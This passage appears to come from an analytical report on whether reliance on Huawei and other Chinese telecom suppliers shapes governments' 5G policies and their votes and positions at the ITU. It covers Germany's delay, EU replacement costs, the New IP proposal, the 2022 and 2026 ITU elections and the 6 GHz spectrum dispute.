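Christie and colleagues report that the four-level and six-level versions gave similar results, so the link with American security ties is probably real. The exact percentages are less reliable. Japan hosts the most American troops, so the 5 per cent figure depends heavily on Japan alone. Germany and South Korea host the next largest forces, and neither had banned Huawei.

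### What the scores leave out

None of the study's 13 predictors measures how much Huawei equipment a country already had or what it would cost to remove. If American allies had less Huawei equipment, that could explain some of the effect that the study attributes to alliances.

The scores also mix government policy with the operators' choice of supplier. New Zealand's government had said it would not ban Huawei, but the country scored 3 because its main operators seemed to be avoiding the company. Spain scored 3 after its largest operator signed with Ericsson and Nokia. Iran was rated less open than Switzerland, with a score of only 2, because it had not yet started building 5G. A company's decision about price or a country's slow rollout can therefore be mistaken for a diplomatic position.

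Some scores are hard to reconcile. Poland scored 4 and Slovakia 3, although both signed 5G security agreements with the United States that, according to the study, effectively shut Huawei out. The scale counts such agreements, and signing one is itself an act of alignment with Washington, so it is not surprising that American allies score higher.

A country with a restrictive score may still have Huawei equipment in its networks. Romania passed a law against Huawei in 5G in May 2021 and the Czech Republic signed an agreement with the United States in 2020, but Strand Consult's *Research Notes* describe Vodafone's networks in both countries as entirely reliant on Huawei. Strand Consult is a Danish telecom consultancy that favours removing Chinese suppliers.

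The patron explanation has clear exceptions too. Thailand and the Philippines, both American treaty allies, scored 1. So did Kuwait and Qatar, which host large American bases.

### Arms from Washington and Beijing

*Technology War Frontier* (Li, 2024), a University of Chicago master's thesis, extends the comparison to 185 countries and includes Chinese as well as American arms. Li counts the 36 countries that banned Huawei or joined the Clean Network as restrictive, and uses a linear regression to estimate how each factor changes the probability of restriction.

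Arms transfers from the United States raised this probability and transfers from China lowered it, by about 1 percentage point for each step on a logarithmic scale. Because of the way Li scaled the data, most of the American effect comes from buying any arms at all. Going from no American arms to the median amount adds about 15 percentage points, and going from the median to the largest amount adds another 10. Three-quarters of the countries received no arms from China, so the estimate for China depends on fairly few countries.

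Li also found that countries predicted to trade more with China tended to restrict Huawei more, and took this as evidence of protectionism. The predictions come from a standard model that uses a country's GDP, its distance from China and its continent, not its actual trade. The result may therefore show only that larger economies restricted Huawei more often, which Christie and colleagues had already found.

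The arms result fits the theory that security patrons influence the choice of supplier, but it does not show whether the arms deliveries came before the decisions on Huawei. Li's arms data cover 2018 to 2023, so they include deliveries made after many governments had decided. The Clean Network was an American programme, so membership measures alignment with the United States as much as policy on Huawei.

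### Alignment came before 5G

The signatures in Dubai are useful here because governments gave or withheld them six years before the disputes over 5G began. The table below combines the ITU's list of signatories with the Huawei scores.

| Stance on Huawei in 2021 | Signed the 2012 treaty | Did not sign | On neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: full use | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| 2: open approach | 16 | 5 | 2 |
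| 3: restrictions or avoidance | 3 | 19 | 1 |
| 4: full ban | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Of the 38 countries that were open to Huawei in 2021, 29 (76 per cent) had signed the treaty, compared with 3 of the 27 (11 per cent) that restricted or avoided Huawei. Those three were Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam. Europe accounts for much of the gap, but not all. Without the European countries, Russia and Turkey, 26 of the 31 open countries had signed, compared with 3 of the 9 that restricted or avoided Huawei. These figures exclude the five countries on neither list.

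Purchases of 5G equipment came too late to explain the signatures. Huawei's older equipment does not seem to explain them either. Rühlig notes that many European countries relied heavily or even exclusively on Chinese radio equipment when the 5G rollout started, but no member of the European Union signed in Dubai. The simplest reading is that governments' political alignment came first and then influenced whom they allowed to build their 5G networks.

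Ecuador's main operator chose Nokia in March 2021, after the United States had offered to help pay off the country's debt to China. An observer who saw only the finished network would miss that offer and might conclude that the Western supplier was drawing Ecuador towards the West.

Reverse causation is a serious problem for any study that relies on recent market shares. Huawei's 5G sales in the 2020s would probably match countries' positions at the ITU closely even if no government had ever voted to please a supplier. Market shares from before 2018 would be a safer measure, since fewer governments then treated buying from Huawei as a political choice.

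### Countries that already ran on Huawei

Outcomes varied widely among countries where Huawei already had a large installed base. In Denmark, Huawei had built two of the three 4G networks, but Strand Consult notes that both operators moved to other suppliers when they upgraded to 5G. They were about to buy new equipment anyway, so they depended on Huawei less than one would expect from its market share.

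Britain moved from restricting Huawei to banning it within six months. In January 2020 the government barred Huawei from the core and limited it to 35 per cent of the radio access network, close to the share it already held in 4G. In July it banned operators from buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they had. Ministers estimated that the two decisions together would cost up to £2 billion and delay the rollout by two to three years.

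Britain's alliance with the United States did not change between January and July, so it cannot explain the timing on its own. In May, Washington barred chipmakers that used American technology from supplying Huawei. British security officials then concluded that they could no longer vouch for equipment that Huawei would have to build with substitute chips. The government also faced a rebellion among its own members of parliament. Months of direct American pressure had only led Britain to limit Huawei's role, and the decisive American step seems to have been making Huawei a less reliable supplier.

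Huawei's large share of Brazil's existing networks seems to have protected it. Christie and colleagues say Huawei built most of the country's 4G. Hamilton Mourão, then vice-president, gave a lower figure in December 2020, saying that Huawei supplied more than 40 per cent of 3G and 4G equipment and that a ban would raise costs for consumers. Jair Bolsonaro's government was politically close to Donald Trump and had expressed support for the Clean Network, but it let operators use Huawei when it auctioned 5G frequencies in November 2021. Huawei was excluded only from a separate network for the federal government, whose suppliers had to meet conditions that Huawei did not meet.

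Brazil's decision is some of the better evidence that dependence on a supplier can limit a government's alignment, because Brazil's leaders sympathised with the side opposed to China. But the decision was about Huawei's own equipment, which Brazil would have had to pay to replace. It would have faced no such cost for voting against China on an unrelated standard.

Malaysia scored 3 because Ericsson won the contract for its national 5G network in July 2021. Operators had previously been expected to choose their own equipment, and Maxis, one of the largest, had signed a 5G agreement with Huawei in 2019. The government instead created a state-owned company to build a single network for all of them, and that company held the tender. Ericsson's contract was worth about 11 billion ringgit (roughly $2.6 billion) over ten years. It was for a new network, so operators did not have to remove Huawei's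 4G equipment.

The Malaysian government later decided to allow a second 5G network and in 2024 chose the operator U Mobile to build it. U Mobile chose Huawei and ZTE as suppliers. Malaysia had not obviously moved towards Washington in 2021 or towards Beijing afterwards, so its two choices of supplier are easier to explain by who ran each purchase than by a change in foreign policy. The study's scores include only the first choice.

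### Germany's long delay

Germany is the hardest case for the theory that countries follow their security patron's position on Huawei. It hosts more American troops than any other country in Europe, and the American ambassador threatened that the United States would stop sharing intelligence with it if it used Huawei. Yet Chinese firms supplied around 60 per cent of Germany's radio access network, and Rühlig expected that share to remain stable until at least 2028.

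The German government told parliament in October 2018 that it had no legal basis for excluding a particular supplier and did not plan to create one. Germany amended its IT security law in 2021. Christie and colleagues gave Germany a 3 because they thought the amended law made it very difficult for Huawei to take part in 5G. Rühlig calls the law mostly procedural and "largely indecisive", and Huawei's market share there supports his view.

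In July 2024 the German government and the country's three mobile operators agreed that the operators would remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and replace the Chinese software that manages the radio network by the end of 2029. Rühlig considers the agreement largely symbolic because Chinese antennas and base stations could stay. Chancellor Friedrich Merz went further in November 2025, when he said that Germany would allow no Chinese components in its 6G network, for which operators have yet to buy equipment.

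In Germany, the foreign ministry and the intelligence agencies were sceptical of Huawei, while the chancellery, the transport ministry and the operators wanted to keep it. Politicians did not divide neatly by party. The state owned about 30 per cent of Deutsche Telekom, the largest operator. The company had stockpiled Huawei parts in Europe in case American sanctions cut off supplies.

Replacement costs alone probably do not explain Germany's delay. Strand Consult counts about 46,000 German sites with Huawei's 5G radio equipment, or 58 per cent of the total, and estimates that replacing the equipment would cost about €50,000 per site. That comes to €2.3 billion, although the firm puts the total at €2.5 billion. Rühlig reports that 6 to 8 per cent of German exports, worth roughly €100 billion a year, went to China over the previous decade. The car industry was especially exposed.

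Fear of losing those sales is a plausible reason for caution, but it reflects dependence on an export market rather than on a supplier. Across countries, Christie and colleagues found no link between exports to China and openness to Huawei. Germany may be unusual, or exports may matter in a few countries with a great deal to lose without affecting the average much.

### How much replacement would cost

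Estimates for the whole European Union are much higher and come mostly from organisations with an interest in the answer. GSMA Intelligence is the research arm of GSMA, the association of mobile operators. Its report *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* puts the direct cost at €30–40 billion, including €16–22 billion for mobile networks. GSMA extrapolated these figures from operators that hold almost half of the market.

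The European Commission expected operators to pay €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year over five years, according to ICTbusiness' *HRV rip out could cost EU up to EUR40 billion*. That totals €17 billion to €21.5 billion. If the Commission counted only mobile networks, its estimate is almost the same as GSMA's, and much of the apparent dispute comes from including fixed lines and the links between network sites.

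The gap with Strand Consult is harder to explain. GSMA's figure for mobile networks is €30–42 per connection. At that rate, the cost for Germany's 173 million or so connections would be €5.2–7.3 billion, at least twice Strand Consult's estimate. Part of the difference could come from counting routine upgrades. CybersecAsia reports critics' objections that GSMA includes equipment operators would have replaced anyway, and that Huawei is a member of the association. Paperjam's *Turning away from Huawei* adds that GSMA had to guess which firms the EU would classify as high-risk, and chose Huawei, ZTE and another Chinese firm, FiberHome.

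Operators would also pay more for equipment. GSMA predicts, using a model, that mobile equipment would become 24 per cent more expensive with fewer suppliers competing. Together with smaller increases for other equipment, this would add €8.5 billion to operators' costs between 2027 and 2030.

A Chinese chamber of commerce gives the largest cost estimate, €367.8 billion over five years (Gao, 2026, *EU Plan to Replace Chinese Technology May Cost USD433 Billion, Report Says*). The estimate covers replacing Chinese suppliers in 18 sectors, including energy and transport, so it is a poor guide to the cost of replacing mobile networks.

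A researcher who measured Germany's dependence by Strand Consult's estimate of replacement cost would rate it less than half as high as one who used GSMA's average, even though the equipment is the same.

### The European Union's rules in 2026

In January 2020, EU governments agreed on a common set of measures known as the 5G toolbox. It advised them to assess each supplier's risk, including political risk, and to keep high-risk suppliers out of sensitive parts of the network. Because the toolbox was not binding, governments made different decisions. Sweden banned Huawei, while France offered time-limited licences that made Chinese equipment a risky investment. Hungary kept its market open to Huawei, partly to protect its economic relations with China.

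On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed to make restrictions compulsory through a revised Cybersecurity Act. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) describes the original draft, under which the EU would first designate a country as a cybersecurity concern. The Commission could then restrict suppliers based in that country or owned or controlled by its nationals or firms. Operators would have three years to remove high-risk suppliers' components from key parts of their mobile networks.

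China objected at once, and its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, submitted formal comments on 17 April. At a World Trade Organization meeting in June, China asked the EU to delete or substantially amend the provisions on countries and suppliers, as reported in Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). European operators also opposed the draft, and the chief executives of 17 of them warned that forced removal could use up the money for building 5G and 6G, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. A paper posted by BEREC (2026), the body of EU telecom regulators, criticised the draft for not accounting for countries with few suppliers or a strong dependence on particular equipment.

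EU governments have since weakened the draft. They proposed a more flexible deadline that would take account of the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports. In late November they also dropped the power to designate countries. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), citing Politico, attributes the loss of that power to fear of Chinese trade retaliation.

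The two concessions correspond to different kinds of dependence. More time helps operators that have Huawei equipment to replace, and would help them even if China had made no threat. Removing the list of countries saves operators nothing, but it spares governments from publicly naming China.

China did not get everything it wanted, because the EU would keep the power to ban or remove equipment from individual companies, according to Kitson (2026) in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*. Huawei could therefore still be excluded from key networks. The text is also not final, as the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* confirms that Parliament decides on an equal footing with the governments. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the Parliament, has already criticised the decision not to name high-risk countries.

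If Politico's account is right, fear of retaliation changed what European governments were willing to say in public more than what they were willing to do about equipment. Because a recorded vote is also public, governments that quietly replace Huawei could still hesitate to oppose China at the ITU, where Huawei actively contributes to standards. Their votes would then make them look more dependent on Chinese suppliers than they are.

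## China's proposals and candidates at the ITU, 2014 to 2026

If states vote with their suppliers, China should have benefited most at the ITU. Huawei and ZTE had built networks for many ITU members, and a Chinese official, Houlin Zhao, was the organization's Secretary-General from 2015 to 2022. During those years Chinese companies asked the ITU to redesign the internet's basic protocols, and in 2022 the members chose between an American and a Russian to succeed Zhao. No state-by-state voting record exists for either episode, so the evidence about Huawei's customers is indirect.

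### More than half of the proposals

ITU standards begin as "contributions", documents in which a member proposes a new standard or a change to an existing one. *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation* (Klotz, 2023) covers 49,076 contributions that 807 governments, companies and other organisations submitted between 2000 and September 2022. Chinese members submitted 35 per cent of these, South Korean members 12 per cent and American members 9 per cent. China's share of each year's contributions grew from about 4 per cent in 2002 to 31 per cent in 2010 and 55 per cent in 2021. Huawei, ZTE and China's three largest operators submitted almost a quarter of all contributions over the whole period.

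These figures measure how hard Chinese members worked at the ITU, not how much support they had. A contribution records what its author wants, so the count would be the same whether Ethiopia's delegates agreed with every Huawei document or objected to all of them. The count also doesn't show which contributions became standards. South Korea's 15 contributors submitted almost 400 documents each, compared with about 217 for each Chinese contributor, but that is weak evidence of how many governments support South Korea.

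China's share also grew because others lost interest. Hoffmann, Lazanski and Taylor (2020), in *Standardising the splinternet*, report that company membership of the ITU's standards arm fell from 650 to 188 over about 20 years. Western governments tended to leave standards to industry, which mostly worked elsewhere. Much of the Chinese work was also on subjects unlikely to attract ministers' attention, with about half of Huawei's contributions going to the study group on optical and home networks.

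Klotz's dataset could still help test for an effect of dependence, because 153 of the contributors are governments. A researcher could check whether governments that bought from Huawei submitted proposals similar to China's. Klotz describes the data but does not make this comparison.

### What New IP would have changed

The Internet Protocol (IP) divides data into packets and gives each one an address. Networks forward the packets without guaranteeing when, or whether, they will arrive. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry proposed that the ITU start work on a successor called New IP. Because the IETF had always maintained the existing protocol, the proposal would have changed who designs the internet as well as how it works.

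Mueller and Yoo's *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda* (2023) describes three main changes under New IP, which would guarantee performance for traffic that cannot tolerate delay, build security into the network itself, and let networks with different types of addresses connect to each other.

Critics thought the security features would give governments too much control. According to Chatham House (2022), New IP would attach permanent identifiers to users, devices and content, and use a blockchain (a shared record that is very hard to alter) to verify who owns each address. The system's operator, which in China would probably be state-owned, could trace people's activity and make the network discard their packets or disconnect their devices.

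Mueller and Yoo doubt that control was the main purpose. China already censors and monitors its internet effectively with the existing protocols, by licensing companies, controlling the points where traffic enters the country and requiring users to register under their real names. They find it equally plausible that China wanted its firms to lead the market for next-generation network equipment. By July 2020 Huawei was presenting the technology as an addition to the internet for industrial uses, with no plan to replace the existing protocols. Critics could reasonably see this as a change of wording in response to bad publicity.

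Huawei had a stake in the result because it would have sold the new equipment. Its customers' interests are harder to judge. A country with Huawei routers might have found the upgrade easier than others would, but would still have had to pay for it.

### The governments that took a side

The clearest opposition on record came from Europe. Chatham House lists two documents from "Austria and others", one sent to the ITU's advisory group on standardization in September 2020 and the other to Study Group 13, which works on future networks, that November. The IETF and other technical bodies also sent critical responses. In December 2020 the study group declined to approve Huawei's proposed research questions because of a "significant number of objections", according to its meeting report, which Mueller and Yoo quote.

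Some of the objectors were probably large Huawei customers. Zaręba (2022), in *A New Opening Appears in the International Telecommunications Union*, attributes the defeat to Western democracies, and many European countries relied heavily on Chinese radio equipment at the time. If these customers were among the objectors, their dependence did not stop them from opposing a project that mattered to Huawei.

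Support for New IP is less well documented. ASG's *ITU Election is Partial Victory for the U.S. in Global Contest* (2022), a consultancy's analysis, names Saudi Arabia, Iran and Russia as supporters but cites no vote or document. All three had also wanted a larger role for governments in Dubai in 2012, well before New IP existed.

Saudi Arabia's earlier behaviour makes dependence on China an unlikely explanation. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Saudi Arabia and Russia were also enthusiastic about ITU standards for Digital Object Architecture, a system for identifying and locating digital records. Robert Kahn, an American engineer, invented the system. The United States disliked the plan, which would have given the ITU a role in managing the system if Kahn's foundation closed. A preference for a stronger ITU explains Saudi support for both technologies, while dependence on Huawei could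 explain only one.

ASG names no other Arab state and no African state as a supporter. Hoffmann and colleagues write that many supporters of the Chinese model receive Belt and Road investment, but they name only Russia and Saudi Arabia. MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes a campaign to market New IP and a related technology, IPv6+, to African countries, and reports plans to introduce IPv6+ in Rwanda, Uganda and elsewhere. Those plans show interest in the product but are not recorded positions on whether the ITU should standardise it.

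### Why friendly votes would not have helped

African governments may have stayed silent because their support could not have changed the result. Mueller and Yoo explain that one state's opposition is enough to stop a draft standard in a study group, and that new research questions also need consensus. Even if 50 governments had spoken for New IP, Austria's group could have blocked it. A customer that wanted to please China could therefore do little to help, and one that disliked the proposal could let others take the blame for stopping it.

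This weakens a common claim about Chinese influence. DFRLab's *China's bid to rewrite the internet's DNA* (2025) describes Chinese companies arriving at the ITU with "votes lined up from friendly governments". Such votes could matter at a radio conference, the article's subject, but are of little use in a study group. A blocked draft can occasionally go to the ITU's standardization assembly, where a simple majority can adopt it, but Mueller and Yoo found that the only drafts referred to the previous two assemblies concerned tariffs, accounting and other policy questions.

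China also has a reason not to push for majority voting on technical standards. The World Trade Organization expects international standards bodies to work by consensus, so if the ITU abandoned consensus, its standards could lose their special status in trade law. That status is one of the main reasons to seek ITU approval for a technology.

New IP did not recover from its defeat. Reid (2024) says in *WTSA-24 Update*, a presentation to network operators, that nobody proposed it at the 2022 assembly, that opponents stopped later attempts in the study groups, and that nothing resembling it appeared at the 2024 assembly. Huawei seemed to have disbanded the team responsible. Chatham House reports, however, that Chinese delegates continued to introduce parts of the design separately, and Zaręba notes that Huawei proposed IPv6+ at the ITU in June 2022, again meeting mainly Western resistance.

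The same rule can preserve text that most members no longer want. Reid reports that in 2024 two states insisted on keeping references to Digital Object Architecture in a resolution on counterfeit devices, and the references stayed.

The African Telecommunications Union's *African Common Proposals for the work of the Assembly* (2024) records which states endorsed each of the region's joint proposals to the ITU's 2024 assembly. If some of those proposals matched Chinese ones, a researcher could compare the endorsers' networks with those of the other African states. This would be a better test than New IP, although a missing endorsement may only mean that a ministry did not answer in time.

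### Elections without a choice

ITU members elect the Secretary-General by secret ballot every four years. Zhao had no challenger in 2014 or 2018. Satellite Markets' *ITU Re-elects Zhao as Director-General* (2018) reports that he received 176 of 178 ballots the second time.

The American Doreen Bogdan-Martin also ran unopposed for a second term in November 2026. She won in Doha with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* and Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*.

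The ballots were secret, but Zhao received 176 votes in 2018 and Bogdan-Martin received 164 in 2026, and the ITU had at most 194 members in either year. At least 176 + 164 − 194 = 146 states must therefore have voted for both a Chinese Secretary-General and an American one. This makes a vote for an unopposed candidate poor evidence of alignment with that candidate's country.

### The contest of 2022

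The members had a real choice only in September 2022, when Bogdan-Martin ran against Rashid Ismailov, a former Russian deputy minister. She won by 139 votes to 25, with 172 states present and voting (ITU, 2022). Eight of those states chose neither candidate, and another 21 of the ITU's 193 members did not take part. Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022) reports that industry officials had expected her to win but were surprised by the margin.

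Most of the states that voted for Zhao in 2018 must also have voted for Bogdan-Martin in 2022. Zhao received 176 votes and Bogdan-Martin 139, and the ITU had 193 member states, so at least 176 + 139 − 193 = 122 states voted for both. Their reasons for supporting a Chinese candidate did not stop them from voting for an American.

The count also means that at most 25 of China's customers voted for Ismailov. If *D* states depend on Chinese equipment, at least *D* − 25 of them did not vote for him. If he was China's preferred candidate, at least that many customers did not vote for China's choice.

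*D* is much less certain. Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, cites an estimate that Huawei built 70 per cent of Africa's 4G networks, and says the company leads the introduction of 5G in about 30 markets. African governments chose Chinese suppliers because they offered competitive equipment, fast construction and financing that Western firms would not match. If the 70 per cent were spread evenly over Africa's 54 states, it would equal about 38 states. But a country can have several networks from different suppliers, so the true number of dependent states could be higher or lower.

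The table below uses both of Gorsky's figures and the 2019 count of 63 countries that had AI surveillance systems from Chinese firms. Because 54 states did not vote for Bogdan-Martin, at least *D* − 54 of the *D* customers must have voted for her.

| Estimate of China's customers | *D* | Did not vote for Ismailov | Voted for Bogdan-Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| African markets where Huawei leads in 5G | 30 | At least 5 | No minimum |
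| 70% of African states | 38 | At least 13 | No minimum |
| Countries with Chinese AI surveillance systems | 63 | At least 38 | At least 9 |

The 5G figure describes the market in 2026, four years after the vote. The 4G figure is closer to the date of the vote but covers only one continent. The surveillance count is worldwide, but a city with Chinese cameras may depend on China much less than a country with a Chinese phone network.

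The calculation rules out a loyal bloc vote by China's customers, but not a strong effect of dependence. If the 38 African customers had voted like everyone else, about five of them would have chosen Ismailov. The true number could be anywhere from 0 to 25. If it was 25, the effect would be very large, because two-thirds of these customers would have supported him and no other state would have.

A better worldwide count of customers would help, because if *D* is above 50, most customers cannot have voted for Ismailov. *D* probably is above 50, since Huawei sells heavily in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East as well as Africa. But even if most customers did not vote for him, they may still have supported him more often than other states did.

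### What else decided the vote

Ismailov probably lost more votes because of the war in Ukraine than for any other reason. Zaręba writes that until recently Russia had been able to persuade about half of the ITU's members to criticise the existing model of the internet. Seven months after the invasion, Russia lost this election and its seat on the ITU Council, the 48-member body that oversees the organisation between conferences. China kept its Council seat at the same conference. The two countries ran in different regional groups, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that many governments were rejecting Russia and would have treated a Chinese candidate differently.

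It is also unclear how strongly China supported Ismailov. ASG says that China favoured him. Before the vote, Mercedes Page, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, pointed to a joint statement from June 2021 in which Russia and China promised to strengthen their efforts at the ITU. But agreement on internet governance does not show that China asked other governments to vote for Ismailov. China needed votes for its own candidates at the same conference, which gave it a reason to avoid offending Bogdan-Martin's supporters. If China did not ask its customers to vote for Ismailov, the result is weak evidence of whether they would have complied.

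Ismailov's career makes the result still harder to interpret because he had worked for Ericsson and Nokia as well as Huawei, where Page says he was an executive. Huawei's customers might have had a special reason to support him, but officials in countries with any of the main suppliers might have known him.

Governments also trade votes. They use a single conference to elect the five top officials, the Council and the Radio Regulations Board, which settles disputes over frequencies and satellite positions. This lets a state promise its vote in one election in return for support in another. A candidate for Secretary-General needed 83 votes in 2022, far more than any one region had. A state may therefore have voted for Bogdan-Martin to gain support for a Council seat.

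The vote for deputy Secretary-General shows that states did not simply choose between a Western and an anti-Western slate. Tomas Lamanauskas of Lithuania won with 105 votes, against 59 for a South Korean candidate and 12 for a Samoan. European and American governments regarded both his victory and Bogdan-Martin's as successes, but at least 34 of her 139 supporters did not vote for him.

According to Zaręba, the secret ballot gave governments some freedom from Russian and American pressure. It would have protected China's customers in the same way, because a supplier state cannot easily punish a vote it cannot see. If dependence works through fear, as Hirschman's theory suggests, it should have the least effect in a secret ballot. Those customers might still have followed China in an open vote.

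The protection may not be complete. *How China became the standard maker* (Lott, 2022) cites reports that Chinese authorities have asked delegates for smartphone pictures to prove how they voted. Lott mentions this while discussing discipline among Chinese participants, and does not say it happened to other countries' delegates at the ITU.

The contested elections of 2026 do not show whether China's customers voted with it either, because we do not know which candidates it supported for the top posts. The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy's election heads to third round* (2026) shows that the deputy's post was much harder to fill than Bogdan-Martin's. Adel Darwish of Bahrain eventually won it. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, reports that Nele Leosk of Estonia unseated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe as head of the development bureau, so no African holds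 one of the top five posts. China and the United States both won seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board, while Russia won nothing.

### Influence through posts and expertise

Many observers think China gains more from the people who run the technical work than from votes. Lott argues that technical leaders affect standards more directly than the Secretary-General does, because they can shape agendas and procedure. In September 2018 Chinese representatives held 8 of the 39 leadership posts in the ITU's 5G bodies, the largest share of any country. China also headed more study groups than any other state.

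Lower-level posts can matter too. Hoffmann and colleagues found that 5 of 12 projects on security for cloud computing and big data had editors from a China Telecom research centre. Huawei chaired the group on "Network 2030", where it presented New IP in October 2019. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* reports that experience in standards bodies is the best predictor of who later becomes a chair, and that Huawei has recruited far more experienced people than any other company.

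Zhao's conduct added to the suspicion. Under him, the ITU signed an agreement with China to cooperate on the Belt and Road Initiative. He publicly defended Huawei and accused the United States of a "loser's attitude" for opposing the company's 5G equipment. American officials complained that Chinese participants had "loaded up the voting" to get their candidates and standards approved.

But New IP is strong evidence that holding posts is not enough to get a proposal adopted. When Huawei proposed it, a Chinese official led the ITU and a Huawei representative chaired the group doing the preparatory work, yet objections still stopped it. ASG notes that the Secretary-General has little influence over the study groups. China also held only about 21 per cent of the 5G posts, well below its share of contributions, which had already reached 33 per cent in 2015. In 3GPP, the IETF and the main Wi-Fi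 standards group, Chinese participants made up a smaller share of chairs than of attendees.

Mueller and Yoo add that approving a standard does not guarantee that anyone will use it. The ITU has twice backed rivals to the internet's protocols, X.25 in the 1970s and a set called OSI in the 1980s and early 1990s. Both lost because network operators and users preferred the existing internet.

This argument is less reassuring where the supplier also builds the network. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinese contracts with foreign countries commonly require Chinese standards. ASG argues that selling more Chinese equipment abroad can settle a debate before it reaches the ITU. IPv6+ did not need the ITU's approval to spread. Huawei counted 84 networks in China that used it in 2021. MERICS attributes the prospects of IPv6+ abroad to subsidised equipment and cheap Chinese financing.

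The Internet Governance Project's *About that Chinese reinvention of the internet* (2020) argues that buying Chinese equipment does not extend the Chinese government's control, just as using Apple or Microsoft products does not put a country under American control. This is probably right about foreign policy, but a purchase can still spread a technical standard. For example, Rwanda could run IPv6+ on Huawei equipment and vote for an American Secretary-General in the same year.

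## The 6 GHz radio band: Wi-Fi or mobile networks

Since 2020, regulators have had to decide who may use the frequencies between 6,425 and 7,125 MHz, known as the upper 6 GHz band. They can leave the band to Wi-Fi, which needs no licence, or assign it to mobile operators for 5G and its successor, 6G. The United States prefers Wi-Fi and China prefers mobile. This dispute has produced many recorded positions, unlike New IP, which produced few, and firms on both sides have money at stake.

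### Two uses for the same frequencies

In April 2020 the American regulator opened the whole 6 GHz band, from 5,925 to 7,125 MHz, to Wi-Fi (Sbeglia Nin, *Global 6 GHz Wi-Fi adoption snapshot*, 2025). China reserved the upper part of the band for mobile networks in 2023 (IEEE ComSoc, *China allocates 6 GHz spectrum for 5G and 6G services*, 2023).

Using the band for Wi-Fi mainly benefits American makers of devices and chips and the platforms that run on them. Fierce Network's *U.S. Wi-Fi industry declares victory at WRC-23* reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all back WifiForward, which campaigns for Wi-Fi use. Using the band for mobile networks benefits Huawei, ZTE, Ericsson and Nokia, which sell the base stations. The two groups overlap somewhat, since Huawei also sells Wi-Fi equipment.

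Wi-Fi and mobile networks both need wide channels. Wi-Fi 7 can use channels of 320 MHz. Three of these fit into the whole 6 GHz band, but only one into the lower part. For 6G, operators want channels of 200 to 400 MHz, according to GSMA's *Where are we now with 6 GHz?*. The upper part would be enough for three operators with 200 MHz each.

Sharing the band is difficult because a mobile base station transmits at high power from a mast and may cover a whole neighbourhood, while a Wi-Fi router transmits weakly inside a building and waits for a clear channel before sending. A mobile signal strong enough to reach phones indoors could keep nearby routers waiting, and thousands of routers could add noise to the operator's network. Operators also do not want to give up indoor coverage. The operators' trade association, GSMA, says similar frequencies supply around 80 per cent of indoor mobile capacity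 in the urban areas they cover.

Regulators also find it hard to reverse a decision, because nobody can recall millions of routers from people's homes and an operator that has paid for a licence expects to keep it for many years. Britain chose a compromise in July 2026. Ofcom's *Expanding access to the 6 GHz band* (2026) gives Wi-Fi priority in the lowest 160 MHz of the upper band and mobile networks priority in the other 540 MHz.

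### What the 2023 conference decided

The ITU's World Radiocommunication Conference met in Dubai from 20 November to 15 December 2023. Delegates had to decide whether to "identify" the band for mobile networks. Manufacturers treat identification as a sign of where they will find customers, although it does not oblige a country to do anything.

Wang's *Report of the Agenda Item Coordinator during WRC-23* (2023), an update for Asian delegations, sets out the proposals as of 7 December. The African and Arab groups wanted to identify the whole upper band for mobile networks in Region 1, which covers Europe, Africa, the former Soviet Union and most of the Middle East. The European group, which includes the home states of Ericsson and Nokia, preferred no change unless the conference met five conditions, including protection for satellite measurements of sea temperature. CITEL, the telecommunications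 body of the Organization of American States, asked for no change anywhere in the world. Communications Daily's *CITEL Endorsed US Position on Unlicensed Use of 6 GHz Band* (2023) describes this as the US position.

ITU (2024) published the result in the conference's Final Acts.

| Footnote | Where it applies | Frequencies identified for mobile | Mentions Wi-Fi use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.457D | Cambodia, Laos, Maldives | 6,425–7,025 MHz | No |
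| 5.457E | All of Region 1 | 6,425–7,125 MHz | Yes |
| 5.457E | All of Region 3 (most of Asia and the Pacific) | 7,025–7,125 MHz | Yes |
| 5.457F | Brazil, Mexico | 6,425–7,125 MHz | Yes |

Under all three footnotes, the identification "does not establish priority in the Radio Regulations", so a listed country may still give the band to Wi-Fi. Brazil and Mexico must also seek their neighbours' agreement before using the band for mobile networks.

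The Region 1 footnote doesn't show what any single state preferred, because it covers states that had proposed no change. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Libya and Somalia broke with the Arab group to propose this jointly, and Malawi, Mozambique and South Sudan broke with the African group in the same way. Their proposals are better evidence of what they wanted. Saudi Arabia's is especially useful because its government reportedly supported New IP and its operators buy from Huawei, yet in this case it opposed the result that China and Huawei wanted.

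China had joined Cambodia, Laos, the Maldives, Myanmar and Sri Lanka in proposing a mobile footnote for some countries in Region 3, and Bangladesh had submitted a similar proposal. Only three of the seven, including Cambodia and Laos, appear in the final text. It is unclear why China and the other three dropped out. All three that remained are small states, and Cambodia and Laos depend on China for trade and political support as well as technology, so we can't tell which kind of dependence, if any, influenced their position.

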